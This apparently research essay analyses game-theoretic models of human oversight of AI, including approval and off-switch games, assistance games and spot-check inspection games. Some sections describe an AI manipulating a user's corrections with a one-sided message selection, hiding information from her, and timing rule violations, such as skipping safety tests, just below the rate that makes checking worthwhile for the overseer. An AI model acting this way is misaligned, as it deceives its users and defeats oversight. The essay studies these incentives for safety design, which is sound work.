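Garber and colleagues call a pair of policies optimal if no other pair has a higher expected payoff, and they state that this is the only optimal pair in the game. Its expected payoff is still below the 2 that someone who saw both the version and the code could get, because under this pair legacy code runs on version 2.0, which loses 1.

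### Fixing the human's policy

A modeller can instead fix the human's policy and let only the AI optimise. Her answer is then a chance node that depends on the version and on whether the AI has asked. Her policy affects only the value of asking. Running legacy code without asking is worth 1 on average, running modern code without asking is worth 0, and dropping either is worth 0.

| Human approves on | Value of asking about legacy code | Value of asking about modern code | AI's best policy | Expected payoff |
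|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 2.0 only | −0.5 | 2.5 | Run legacy, ask about modern | 1.75 |
| Version 1.0 only | 1.5 | −2.5 | Ask about legacy, drop or run modern | 0.75 |
| Both versions | 1 | 0 | Run or ask about legacy, anything for modern | 0.5 |
| Neither version | 0 | 0 | Run legacy, anything for modern | 0.5 |

The table also confirms that 1.75 is the joint optimum. It covers all four deterministic human policies, and the last column gives the highest payoff the AI can achieve against each. Randomising cannot raise the payoff, because a player with a random policy can switch to a deterministic best response without lowering the common payoff, and then the other player can do the same.

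### A habit that confirms itself

A human who approves only on version 2.0 therefore leads the AI to the joint optimum, while one who approves only on version 1.0 leads it to a pair of policies worth only 0.75. In the second case, suppose the AI drops modern code, although running it would be worth the same on average. The human then receives requests only about legacy code, which is worth 3 on version 1.0 and −1 on version 2.0. Approving only on version 1.0 is therefore a best response to the AI's policy, which is itself a best response to hers.

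The two policies form an equilibrium, although the pair is worth 1 less than the optimum. It is even worth less than the 1 they would get if the AI always asked and she gave her best response. Neither of them can escape by changing policy alone:

| | Human approves on 2.0 only | Human approves on 1.0 only |
|---|---|---|
| AI runs legacy, asks about modern | 1.75 | −0.75 |
| AI asks about legacy, drops modern | −0.25 | 0.75 |

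Her experience would not reveal the loss, because all the code she approves works and all the code she stops would have failed. The loss comes from modern code that would have worked on version 2.0, but the AI never asks her about it.

She could have acquired the habit for good reasons. If nine out of ten pieces of code used to be legacy code and an earlier AI always asked, approving was worth 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 5 = 2.2 on version 1.0 and −0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = −0.4 on version 2.0. Suppose modern code then becomes as common as legacy code, and a designer estimates her policy from her past behaviour and trains a new AI against it. The new AI asks only about legacy code, so her policy is still a best response, and the designer will find that it is if he checks.

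In a common-payoff game, every optimal pair of policies is an equilibrium, because neither player can raise the common payoff by changing policy alone. The file-deletion game also has an equilibrium that is not optimal. A modeller who treats the human as a player must therefore specify which equilibrium the human and the AI will reach, and choosing the optimal pair is an additional assumption.

### More information can mean less asking

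Garber and colleagues prove simple results for two extreme cases. If the AI's observations add nothing to what the human's observations reveal about the situation, some optimal pair of policies has the AI always ask. If the human's observations add nothing to the AI's, some optimal pair has the AI never ask. The original off-switch game is an example of the first case, though neither result requires the better-informed player to know everything.

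It would be natural to expect that between these extremes, the AI asks more as the human learns more and asks less as it learns more itself. Both expectations can fail. In a variant of the file-deletion game, there are three equally likely versions and two equally likely types of code, with these payoffs:

| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

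If the human sees only the first digit of the version number, the optimal AI always asks. She approves on version 2.0 and stops the AI otherwise, so the expected payoff is (3 + 3)/6 = 1. (An appendix gives 2/3 and reverses her policy, but both are mistakes.) If she sees the full number, she can also approve on version 1.1, where code B works. But this makes her answers worse for code A, so the AI runs code A without asking and asks only about code B. The expected payoff rises to (1 − 2 + 3 + 3 + 3)/6 = 4/3.

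An AI can also ask less because it knows less. In another of their examples, an AI offers to fix the bugs in a programmer's code, and might introduce new ones. She is equally likely to be a novice or an expert, which only she knows, and the number of bugs is equally likely to be in any of three ranges:

| | Few bugs | Some bugs | Many bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Expert | −4 | −1 | 2 |

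An AI that can tell the three ranges apart asks unless there are many bugs. The novice accepts its help and the expert refuses, which gives an expected payoff of 11/6. If the AI cannot tell "some" from "many", it asks only when there are few bugs and otherwise goes ahead without asking, which lowers the expected payoff to 10/6. If it asked when there were some or many bugs, the expert would avoid a loss of 1 but give up a gain of 2.

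The payoff itself behaves as expected in these examples. Garber and colleagues show that better information never lowers the payoff of an optimal pair, provided that "better" means the following. One set of observations is more informative than another if adding noise to each player's observations separately would turn the first set into the second. (The two sources of noise may share a random draw.)

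The condition matters because information can become more useful when it moves from one player to another. Suppose that the human and the AI each see one of two random binary digits, and that acting has a payoff of 2 if the digits differ and −1 if they match. Their best expected payoff is 0.75. If the human instead sees only whether the digits differ and the AI sees nothing, they have less information between them, but their best expected payoff rises to 1 because the human knows whether acting will help.

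### What messages change

Better communication never lowers the optimal payoff either. In the file-deletion game, a single message with two possible values would be enough to achieve a payoff of 2. If the AI could tell the human which type of code it had, it would always ask, and she would always decide correctly. If she could tell the AI her version instead, it could decide correctly without asking.

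An AI can ask the human less often because its message is too limited to describe everything it knows. Garber and colleagues give an example, but their proof overlooks an equally good policy in which the AI always asks. The payoffs below, adapted from theirs, break the tie. The human sees the system, the AI sees the type of code, and all twelve combinations are equally likely.

| | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 |
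|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 5 | −10 | −2 |
| System B | −10 | 5 | −2 |
| System C | −10 | −10 | 3 |
| System D | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Without messages, the optimal AI always asks and the human approves only on system D, for a payoff of 30/12 = 2.5. With two possible messages, the AI asks about types 1 and 2, using a different message for each, and runs type 3 without asking. The human approves type 1 on systems A and D and type 2 on systems B and D, which raises the payoff to 39/12 = 3.25. If the AI also asked about type 3, two types would have to share a message, and the payoff would be at most 38/12. With three messages, the AI can identify each type, so it always asks, and the payoff is 43/12.

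Messages from the human can have the opposite effect. In another example, the AI asks about only one of five types of code when the human cannot send a message. When she can send one of two messages, the AI sometimes asks about two more types, and the payoff rises from 1 to 1.3. Someone who stopped her from sending messages to make the AI rely on her more would therefore make it ask less.

### A human who reads nothing into a request

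The human in an optimal pair knows the AI's policy, so she can infer something about the code from the AI's decision to ask. Garber and colleagues also study a human who ignores this evidence and acts only on her own observations, so her policy is fixed. They argue that this human is more realistic, citing experiments in which people who could not coordinate beforehand tended to reason only one or two steps ahead.

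In the file-deletion game, this human approves only on version 2.0, because she decides as if the AI always asked. The AI's best response then produces the optimal pair without any coordination. Modelling the human as a fixed policy therefore gives the same result as modelling her as a player in the optimal pair. The same is true of the three-version variant and the bug-fixing example, so the human's inferences from requests cannot explain why the AI asks less in those games.

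Ignoring a request can be costly in other games. Let the human see the system and the AI see the code, with six equally likely combinations:

| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 1 | 1 |
| System 2 | 2 | −3 |
| System 3 | −4 | −4 |

A human who ignores what the AI's requests imply approves only on system 1, since code on system 2 is worth −0.5 on average. The AI always asks, and the expected payoff is 2/6. If she could see only whether she had system 3, she would approve on the other two, where code is worth 0.25 on average. The AI would then ask about code A and drop code B, raising the expected payoff to 3/6. She does better with less information, so an AI that could choose what she saw would have a reason to hide the system number from her.

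A human player who saw the exact system could also get 3/6. If the AI asked only about code A, she would know that a request on system 2 meant a gain of 2 and would approve it. The AI's reason to withhold the system number therefore comes from the human's policy being fixed.

### What optimal joint play takes for granted

Even with a shared payoff, the human and the AI can play an optimal pair of policies only if they both know the game's rules and probabilities, work out the same pair, and rely on each other to follow it. Garber and colleagues assume that the structure of the game is common knowledge, and they analyse the optimal pair without modelling how the players arrive at it.

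Uncertainty about the human's policy can stop the AI from asking altogether. In the file-deletion game, the AI might assign probability r to the human approving on version 2.0 only and 1 − r to her approving on version 1.0 only. Running legacy code without asking is worth 1 and asking about it is worth 1.5 − 2r, so asking is better only if r is below ¼. Asking about modern code is worth 5r − 2.5, which is positive only if r is above ½. When r is between ¼ and ½, the AI never asks, and its expected payoff is 0.5. The AI in this game knows what the human wants but is uncertain how she will answer, whereas in the off-switch game it was uncertain what she wanted, which gave it a reason to ask.

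*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* quantifies the loss when a human and an AI fail to agree on what a request means. A warehouse robot proposes to fetch an item from a high shelf, and its sensors tell it whether the shelf is sound. The operator can't see this and thinks there is a 30% chance that the shelf is about to collapse. Fetching the item is worth 430 to her if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is not, so it is worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 on average. If she doesn't treat a request for permission as evidence about the shelf, she will approve it. Asking carries a penalty of 100, so the robot goes ahead without asking, and if the shelf is unsound, it collapses.

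If both understood that the robot asks only about dangerous shelves, the operator would stop it each time it asked. The robot gives probability 0.5 to her minding a collapse, and otherwise expects her to prefer going ahead. Even with this uncertainty, the shared understanding is worth an average of 0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96 more than never asking. But never asking is also part of an equilibrium, because a robot that expects her to ignore its requests does better by not making them, and an operator who receives no requests loses nothing by planning to ignore them.

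Repetition can move the two out of this equilibrium. The operator may see enough collapses to become suspicious of the robot's proposals. Or the robot can ask about a dangerous shelf even though she will ignore the request this time. If she knows that it asks only about dangerous shelves, she learns before the next round that the shelf is dangerous and can stop the robot from then on. The robot wastes one request, and the operator probably suffers one more accident. This still assumes that she knows the robot's rule for asking, although she is slow to act on it.

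An optimal pair can also be hard to compute. Garber and colleagues prove that deciding whether any pair reaches a given payoff is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves all large cases quickly. They show that a fast method for this could also be used to quickly split a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them, a standard hard problem. If the human ignores what requests imply, both her policy and the AI's best response are quick to compute.

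Designers may not want the optimal pair even if the human and AI can reach it. Garber and colleagues point out that the model's payoff may omit some of what the human cares about, and an AI that bypasses her to maximise that payoff would then be concerning. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes an AI that puts waiting for the human ahead of its task payoff. This AI asks regardless of what either of them knows, so changes in information no longer affect how often it asks.

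In the file-deletion game without messages, this AI would get 1 instead of 1.75 with a human who approves only on version 2.0. With a human who approves only on version 1.0, it would get (3 − 5)/4 = −0.5, which is worse than never running any code. Nayebi proves that an AI can be fully open to correction and still leave the human worse off. Nayebi's guarantee that the human benefits requires her to be vigilant in Carey and Everitt's sense. The human who approves only on version 1.0 is vigilant when the AI asks only about legacy code, but not when it always asks.

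Nayebi's AI can also send messages, and it ranks telling the truth above its task payoff too. If it could say which type of code it had, and the human understood the message and acted on it, always asking would be worth 2.

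## Correcting an AI that interprets the correction

In the cases so far, the human has told an AI system either to stop or to go ahead. A correction can carry more information, such as how far to turn a dial or which of two results she prefers. The AI then has to work out what she wants from what she says or does, and she may choose her words or actions based on how she expects the AI to interpret them.

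### A setting of 50 and a wish for 60

Suppose an AI runs a company's spam filter, which has a strictness setting between 0 and 100, now at 50. A user wants 60 but can type in any value m. The AI moves the setting a fraction k of the way from 50 to m, so the new setting is 50 + k(m − 50). The AI's designer chose k = ½ because he thinks users exaggerate.

A user who simply states her wish types 60 and gets 55. A user who anticipates the rule types 70 and gets 60.

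The designer later asks users what they had wanted and works out which k would have given it to them. For the user who wanted 60 and typed 70, that k is (60 − 50)/(70 − 50) = ½, which matches the k he chose. Any other k of at least 0.2 would also have matched, because she would have typed 50 + 10/k. (Below 0.2, she would have needed to type more than 100, the scale's maximum.) The designer thinks he has measured how much she exaggerates, but she exaggerates only because of his rule.

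Fitting k to the user who typed 60 would give k = 1. If half of the users are literal and half anticipate the rule, k = 0.6 gives the smallest squared error. Those who anticipate the new rule then type about 66.7, the next refit gives about 0.71, and further refits approach 1. With any share of literal users, k eventually approaches 1, but if every user anticipates the rule, k never changes.

The meaning of a correction therefore depends on how the user expects the AI to interpret it. A user who types 70 wants 60 if she expects the AI to take a half step, and 70 if she expects it to take her at her word. The designer could model the user who expects a half step as a chance node that states 50 plus twice the change she wants, which is accurate as long as k is ½. But if he used that node to predict the effect of k = 1, he would expect a user who wants 60 to type 70 and get 70, when she would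 actually anticipate the full step and type 60.

### Teaching instead of acting well

People also correct machines by showing them what to do. Inverse reinforcement learning methods estimate a person's objective from her behaviour, usually assuming that she pursues that objective well and ignores the machine. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues argue in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) that this assumption rules out most teaching. Someone who makes a cup of coffee efficiently in front of a robot doesn't show it where the spare coffee is or what to do if the pot has been left on the heat.

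"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" proposes a game in which a human and a robot receive the same payoff, which depends on a parameter θ that only the human knows. The human has a reason to teach the robot about θ because the robot will act on what it learns, and the robot has a reason to learn because its own payoff also depends on θ.

In their example, the human first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1.

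A human who only wants to do well on her own turn makes two paperclips if θ is above ½ and two staples if it is below. She makes one of each only if θ is exactly ½. The robot's best response is to make 90 of whatever she made two of, and 50 of each if she made one of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49. If she makes two staples, they are worth 1.02 and the robot's 90 staples are worth 45.9, for a total of 46.92. If she makes one of each, her items are worth 1 and the robot's are worth 50, so she gives up 0.02 on her own turn but gains 4.1 on the robot's.

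More generally, making one of each gives a total of 51, while making two staples gives 92(1 − θ). She should therefore make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. The robot has no reason to change its replies, because the average θ after one of each is still ½, so the two policies form an equilibrium. In this small game, teaching raises the average total only from 69 to about 69.3, because it matters only when θ is near ½.

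Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching in a simulation. A human steered a robot around a grid for the first half of the time, and the robot then started from a random square and acted alone. The value of each square depended on 3 or 10 features, and they drew 500 random objectives for each case. The robot always used the same inverse reinforcement learning method. One simulated human steered for the highest reward during the demonstration. The other chose the path τ that maximised

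φ(τ)·θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖².

The first term is the reward along the path. The second penalizes the distance between the path's features and those the robot would expect from someone with her objective. The parameter η sets how much she cares about communicating. In one illustration, the first human went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned little else. The second visited both good areas.

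The teaching human did better on all three measures, including the reward the robot lost by not knowing her true objective, and the differences were statistically significant (p < 0.0001). She did best when the robot expected her behaviour to be somewhere between random and perfect. A robot that expected random behaviour learned nothing, while one that expected perfect behaviour couldn't distinguish between objectives with the same best path.

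Both humans in the experiment were programs, so it shows that a human does better by teaching this robot, but not that people teach this way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that experienced users will, and warn designers that assuming users behave as experts gives them a reason not to.

### What fixing her policy gains and loses

Games in which an assistant shares the human's payoff but doesn't know her goal are also called assistance games. If the modeller fixes the human's policy, an assistance game becomes a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a problem in which a single agent acts without seeing everything about its environment. The human's goal is a hidden part of that environment. The assistant acts on probabilities for what her goal might be and updates them as it observes her actions.

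Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain why the human can be treated as part of the robot's environment only if her policy is fixed. If her action depends on her goal and the state of the world, its probability is the same whatever the robot intends to do later. If she plans around the robot's beliefs, that probability depends on the robot's whole plan, so the environment would change each time the robot considered a different plan.

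Fixing the human's policy makes the problem much smaller. A standard method for solving for both policies at once has to choose an action for the robot together with a rule that gives the human's action for every goal she might have. With three actions each and six possible goals, there are 3⁶ × 3 = 2,187 such combinations at each step, compared with three when only the robot's action has to be chosen. *AssistanceZero* (2025), which defines an assistant's best response to a fixed human policy, studies an environment with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals and describes earlier work as limited to around ten or fewer.

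A model that treats the human as part of the environment leaves out the human's reason to teach. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make this point about an earlier model by Fern and colleagues. A modeller could write a teaching habit into a fixed policy for the human, but would have to know the habit in advance, and it might suit only one robot.

Malik and colleagues measured the loss in a simulated kitchen. At each step, a human and a robot each add one ingredient or nothing, and they get a reward of 1 if they complete the meal the human wants. A sandwich needs one meat and two bread, and soup needs one meat, one bread and two tomatoes. The robot begins with meat. A human who plans as if she were alone often starts with an ingredient that both recipes need, which leaves the robot unsure. In the two-player solution, she adds tomatoes if she wants soup and does nothing if she wants a sandwich.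 Doing nothing would waste a step if she were alone, but here it lets the robot infer that she doesn't want soup.

In tests with three ingredients and varying numbers of recipes, the two-player solution always produced the right meal, while the other approach failed up to half the time. Malik and colleagues then paired simulated humans with robots trained on different assumptions about them. With four recipes, humans who taught got the right meal more than 90% of the time on average, even when their choices were noisy. Humans who didn't teach got it about 70% of the time if they were otherwise rational and 40% if they were not. A very preliminary trial found some signs that real people do teach.

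Modelling the human as strategic can be computationally manageable. Malik and colleagues noticed that because the human knows her own goal, an algorithm considering a plan for the robot can directly calculate what each action would be worth to her. It can then choose her best action instead of searching through every possible rule she might follow. On a problem with two ingredients and three recipes, this cut the computing time from 395 seconds to 0.11 seconds. With four recipes, the standard method ran out of memory. The same algorithm can handle a softmax human, whose errors follow a fixed formula but whose choices still take account of the robot's plan.

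### A robot that nobody can correct

The spam filter's user could get what she wanted by exaggerating. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) describe a case where a wrong assumption about the human leaves her with no correction that works.

A human and a robot are building one of two shapes from four blocks, two of which are already in place. The human places the third block and the robot places the fourth. Shape A needs both remaining blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Each correct block earns 1 point and each wrong block loses 1.

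Suppose the robot assumes that she ignores it and picks at random among the moves that suit her shape. She would always choose the side for A, but only half of the time for B. If b is the robot's prior probability that she wants A, a block at the side raises it to

b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b).

This is below ½ whenever b is below ⅓. With b = 0.2, for example, it is ⅓, so the robot puts its own block on top and completes B. If she puts her block on top instead, the robot takes this as proof that she wants B and adds a block at the side. Either way it builds B, so a human who wants A cannot get it. Assuming she is more rational doesn't help, because the calculation already assumes she never makes a mistake.

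Lazarski and Fernández Fisac propose a robot that reasons one step further. It assumes that the human anticipates the first robot's response, and that the first robot sometimes errs, more often when its options are close in value. If she wants B, she does better to start with a block on top, because the first robot is then sure of her goal and rarely errs. If she wants A, she does better to start with one at the side. The new robot therefore reads a block at the side as A and a block on top as B, whatever its prior. She doesn't have to choose a worse move to signal her goal, because each placement is a good move for the shape it indicates.

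The robot's assumption can be wrong in either direction. With b = 0.2 and no errors in carrying out their choices, the probability that they build the right shape is:

| | Human ignores the robot | Human anticipates the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Robot assumes she ignores it | 80% | 80% |
| Robot expects her to signal | 60% | 100% |

The first robot gets 80% by always building B. The second fails with half of the humans who want B and ignore the robot, because that half start at the side and the robot infers that they want A. On average, humans who ignore the robot would be better off with the first one.

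Lazarski and Fernández Fisac acknowledge earlier doubts about robots that rely on the human to signal. They reply that such a robot responds more to her actions, and so gives her more control, even if its model of her is inaccurate. The table supports this in one sense. With the first robot, the human has nothing useful to learn, while with the second she can get either shape, but only once she has learned how it reads her.

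The signals may also depend on a very small difference in value. The more reliable the imagined first robot is, the less the starting position matters to a human who wants B. If b = 0.2 and this robot errs about 34% of the time after a block at the side and 12% of the time after one on top, starting on top is worth about 0.44 more to her than starting at the side. If the robot is ten times as sensitive to differences in value, its error rates fall to about 0.13% and almost zero, and the difference falls to about 0.0025. A perfectly rational human would still act on that difference, but a real one might not notice it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show that the human's precision has to grow exponentially to keep up with such a robot.

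### Why one human is truthful and the other exaggerates

In the signalling game of Benavoli and colleagues, the human sends the AI a list of her preferences before it acts. Their example is a cook who reports which of two amounts of butter she prefers in a risotto, for several pairs. The game runs as follows:

1. Nature draws the human's utility function and any noise in her judgement.
2. She sends a list of choices between options.
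3. The AI uses the list to update its beliefs about her utility.
4. It adopts a new option, keeps the existing one, or defers to her.
5. If it defers, she picks one of the two.

Benavoli and colleagues first assume that each type of human can send only one message, the one that matches her preferences and noise. This makes her message a chance node, although she is nominally a player. They later let her send any list as her message and conclude that an honest one is always best for her, because the AI is trying to maximise her payoff.

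They make an exception for random noise. If a passing error makes her rank the existing recipe above one she would enjoy more, they say her best message is one that gives the AI the same wrong ranking. They expect honesty to be the better policy if she and the AI interact repeatedly, but leave the proof to future work.

A shared payoff can't be the whole explanation, because the spam filter's AI is also trying to give the user what she wants. One difference is how the AI interprets the message. If the filter's AI took statements at face value (k = 1), honesty would be its user's best policy too. The half step gives her a reason to exaggerate, and an AI could reach it by sound reasoning. Suppose the AI believes that users' wishes are normally distributed around 50 and that their statements are honest but contain random errors with the same variance as the wishes. By Bayes' rule, its best estimate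 is then halfway between 50 and her stated value. If she knows exactly what she wants, honesty gets her a worse result because the AI allows for errors she hasn't made.

The other difference is that Benavoli and colleagues take the new option as given and let the human choose at the end. If she is rational, the AI is uncertain and messages are free, deferring to her is always optimal for the AI. She then gets the better of the two options whatever she said earlier, so she has nothing to gain from lying. The user of the filter has no final choice. Even if she could reject the new setting, she would have a reason to lie, because her statement determines what the AI offers. An honest statement would get her an offer of 55, which she would accept over 50, but typing 70 would get her a setting she likes better.

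Benavoli and colleagues also consider messages that carry a penalty. The penalty for the first list doesn't affect the AI's choice, because the human has already sent it. But deferring requires one more message, so the AI defers only if waiting for her decision gains more than the penalty for that message. In the off-switch example where waiting was worth 6 and acting 2, it would defer at any penalty below 4. When it was 99% sure that the action was good, waiting was worth 9.9 and acting 9.8, so a penalty of just over 0.1 would make it bypass her. An AI that is certain of her utility never defers if messages carry a penalty, even to a rational human. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that a human who values the off switch should not penalise the AI for messages.

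Costs also weaken the case for honesty. If the AI doesn't defer, its own estimate decides the outcome, so a human whose honest answers would lead the AI to the wrong estimate has a reason to distort them.

Whether the AI defers also depends on how it stores what it has learned. Benavoli and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations in which the AI received 30 noisy preferences. When it kept only its single best estimate of the human's utility, it never deferred. Three methods that kept some measure of uncertainty led it to defer in some cases, and the differences between them were small.

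### Changing what the human will ask for

An AI that learns from corrections may be able to influence the corrections it receives. Whether it has a reason to depends on what its reward is based on. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) compares two designs. In reward modelling, the AI's reward comes from a model trained on human feedback, which depends on the human's preferences and on what the AI has already done. A directed path therefore runs from the AI's action through the feedback to its later reward. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the reward depends directly on the human's true preferences, and the human's actions only help the AI infer them. *AssistanceZero* likewise claims that assistance games remove incentives for deception.

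The spam filter illustrates the difference. Suppose the AI's reward is 10 minus the distance between the filter's final setting and a target, with another 2 subtracted if the AI has to change the setting. When the user asks for 60, the AI can move the filter there. It can also show her a one-sided selection of messages that the filter would wrongly block at 60. She then asks it to leave the filter at 50, and it does.

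| Target and human model | Move to 60 | Show the selection and do as she then asks |
|---|---|---|
| Her final request, fixed human policy | 8 | 10 |
| Her original wish, fixed human policy | 8 | 0 |
| Her final request, player who knows the AI's policy | 8 | 8 |

In the first row, the AI gains 2 by persuading her, although the filter ends up 10 away from what she wanted. In the second row, it gains nothing by persuading her. In the third row, the player ignores the selection, as the factory manager ignored reports that were always glossy, and asks for 60 again. This influence therefore shows up when we model the human as a fixed policy with an arrow from the AI's action to her request, but not when we model her as a fully informed player. The exaggerated 70 was the reverse, since the fixed policy missed it and the player model revealed it.

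The table assumes that the selection changes only what she asks for. If it also changes what she wants, a target based on her final wish gives the same figures as the first row, and the AI again gains by persuading her. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning can't represent this case, because it defines θ as static. Rewarding the true goal removes the motive to deceive only if the AI can't change that goal.

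Allowing preferences to change isn't enough to reveal the problem. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets the human's preferences differ from round to round but fixes the whole sequence before the game begins, so nothing that happens in the game can change them. It also proves fundamental limits on learning optimal assistance in the adaptive setting, which this restriction excludes.

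People's preferences also change without manipulation. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) points out that inferring someone's preferences from her choices assumes they stay the same, although people often learn what they like by trying things, such as different ways of arranging a desk. A later review by one of its authors, *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*, notes that observations of people's behaviour often come from this period of learning. An AI that held the filter's user to her first request could therefore be ignoring what she had learned since.

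If the messages the AI showed her were a fair sample, and a setting of 60 would block mail she needs, her second request would be the better guide. Using her original wish as the target would then penalise the AI for informing her. Her requests are 60 and then 50 both in this case and in the case of one-sided selection, so to distinguish the two, the modeller needs a variable for what the filter does to her mail and a utility for her that depends on it.

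## How often to check: a responsive overseer taken as fixed

In most of the cases so far, the human responded to something in front of her, such as a report or a request for approval, but much oversight consists of spot checks. A person responsible for thousands of an AI system's actions can check only some of them, and has to decide how many before she knows what she will find. She probably chose her checking rate based on how often the AI was breaking the rules. A modeller may want to write that rate into a chance node because it is easy to measure, but it may not hold for a new AI, which may break the rules more or less often.

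### Three checking rates

Suppose an AI system carries out tasks for a company and can break a rule on any of them, for instance by skipping a slow safety test. A violation gains it 1 if nobody checks the task and loses it 4 if somebody does. Complying is worth 0 either way. A check costs the human overseer 1 and stops any violation it finds, while an unchecked violation costs her 10. Neither sees the other's choice before choosing. Game theorists call this an inspection game. Its payoffs, with the AI's first, are:

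| | Human checks | Human doesn't check |
|---|---|---|
| AI violates | −4 and −1 | 1 and −10 |
| AI complies | 0 and −1 | 0 and 0 |

If the overseer checks a fraction q of the tasks, the AI's expected payoff from a violation is (1 − q) − 4q = 1 − 5q, so it violates when q is below 0.2. If the AI violates on a fraction p of tasks, she loses an average of 10p by leaving a task unchecked, so she checks when p is above 0.1.

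Suppose the modeller treats the overseer's past rate of checking as a chance node. If that rate was 0.3, a violation is worth −0.5 to the AI, and the model predicts that the AI will always comply. But checking an AI that always complies wastes money. Once the overseer notices this, she stops checking, and the AI then does best to violate every time.

If her past rate was 0.1, a violation is worth 0.5 and the model predicts one on every task. Her expected loss per task would then be 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.1 if she kept to her rate, but only 1 if she checked everything, so she checks everything. In both cases, the predicted behaviour gives her a reason to abandon the rate the prediction assumed.

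The game's only equilibrium is a checking rate of 0.2 and a violation rate of 0.1. At these rates, the AI gets 0 on average whether it violates or complies, and the human loses 1 on average whether or not they check.

A modeller who enters 0.2 as the checking rate has the right rate but learns little from it. The AI is indifferent at that rate, so any violation rate from 0 to 1 is optimal in his model, and the model shows no incentive to violate or to comply. The equilibrium violation rate of 0.1 is the overseer's loss from making a check divided by her loss from an unchecked violation, and a model with only the AI's utility contains neither number. The diagram doesn't show an incentive to influence the overseer either. She chooses without seeing what the AI does, so no arrow runs from the violation to the check, and the graphical criterion rules out an instrumental control incentive on the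 check.

Yet the AI can gain by influencing her through its policy. If it violates on 9% of tasks and she knows this, she loses an average of 0.9 per unchecked task, which is less than she would lose by checking. She therefore never checks, and the AI gets 0.09 per task instead of 0.

### Rain and the police

In *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis* (1989), the political scientist George Tsebelis uses the name "Robinson Crusoe fallacy" for the mistake of treating a responsive opponent as a fixed probability. Crusoe behaved as if he were alone on his island until he found a footprint. Tsebelis compares deciding whether to go out without an umbrella with deciding whether to speed. People's decisions don't affect the chance of rain, but the chance of meeting the police depends on how much people speed, because the police prefer to patrol when drivers break the law and to save the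 effort when they don't.

The fallacy leads to wrong conclusions about penalties. Suppose the company raises the AI's loss for a checked violation from 4 to 9. With the checking rate fixed at 0.2, the value of a violation falls from 0 to 0.8 − 1.8 = −1, so violations stop in the one-agent model. But in equilibrium, violations continue at the same rate and the human checks less.

| | Violation rate | Checking rate | Human's cost per task |
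|---|---|---|---|
| Original game | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Penalty of 9 instead of 4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Check costs 0.5 instead of 1 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The violation rate has to leave the human indifferent between checking and not checking, and the AI's penalty doesn't affect that rate. Tsebelis shows that rewards for compliance don't affect it either, and that only a change in the checker's payoffs does.

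As indirect evidence, he cites a 1978 review for the US National Academy of Sciences, which found that research had not rigorously confirmed that penalties deter crime. This is weak support, since a modest effect and poor data could have produced the same inconclusive results. His article also drew criticism in Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis (1990), where William Bianco argues for a repeated game, and Peter Ordeshook argues that two-person games are not enough and that the original analysis contains technical errors.

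Tsebelis mentions another objection in a note, that the police may respond to drivers as a group but no single driver affects how often they patrol. A fixed probability may therefore be accurate for a single driver. The same would be true of one small AI system among many that an inspector oversees. But if a company runs thousands of copies of one AI system, changing that system's policy changes how all of them behave at once, and the overseer is likely to respond.

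Tsebelis also claims that the equilibrium rates stay the same if the police choose their rate first and the public then responds. This is true only if the police can still lower their rate afterwards. If the overseer can bind herself to checking 21% of tasks, a violation is worth −0.05 to the AI on average, so the AI always complies, and she pays 0.21 per task instead of 1. A heavier penalty now helps her, because with a penalty of 9 she needs to check only slightly more than 10% of tasks. A chance node would represent this overseer correctly, since she keeps to her rate even though she would save money by checking less.

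### Economic policy and the people it affects

The circularity in the inspection game can arise whenever a modeller estimates a responsive human's policy from her past behaviour:

1. The modeller observes the human while the AI follows one policy, and estimates her policy from what she does.
2. He uses the estimate to choose a new policy for the AI.
3. The human learns how the AI now behaves and changes her own policy, so the AI's new policy may no longer be the best one.

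Economists know this problem from Robert Lucas's *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). The forecasting models he criticised had the form

y_{t+1} = F(y_t, x_t, θ, ε_t),

where y is the state of the economy, x is government policy and ε is a random shock. The parameters θ summarise how people spend, invest and set prices, and economists estimated them from past data. To compare policies, they varied x and kept θ the same. But θ reflects people's decisions, which depend on what they expect the government to do.

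One of his examples concerns inflation and output. Sellers see the price of their own product but not the general level of prices, so they mistake part of an unexpected general rise for higher demand for their product and produce more. Suppose output rises 0.5% above its trend for each percentage point of inflation beyond what sellers expect, and inflation has averaged 2%. Past data will show output 1% above trend in years with 4% inflation. A government that assumed this relationship was fixed might hold inflation at 4% to gain the extra output. Once sellers expected 4%, output would return to its trend.

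Lucas proposes replacing the fixed θ with a function θ(λ), where λ describes the government's policy rule. Economists would then estimate how people's behaviour varies with the rule. He thinks they can hope to do this only for rules the public knows and understands, and concludes that policymakers who want to forecast citizens' responses "must take the latter into their confidence".

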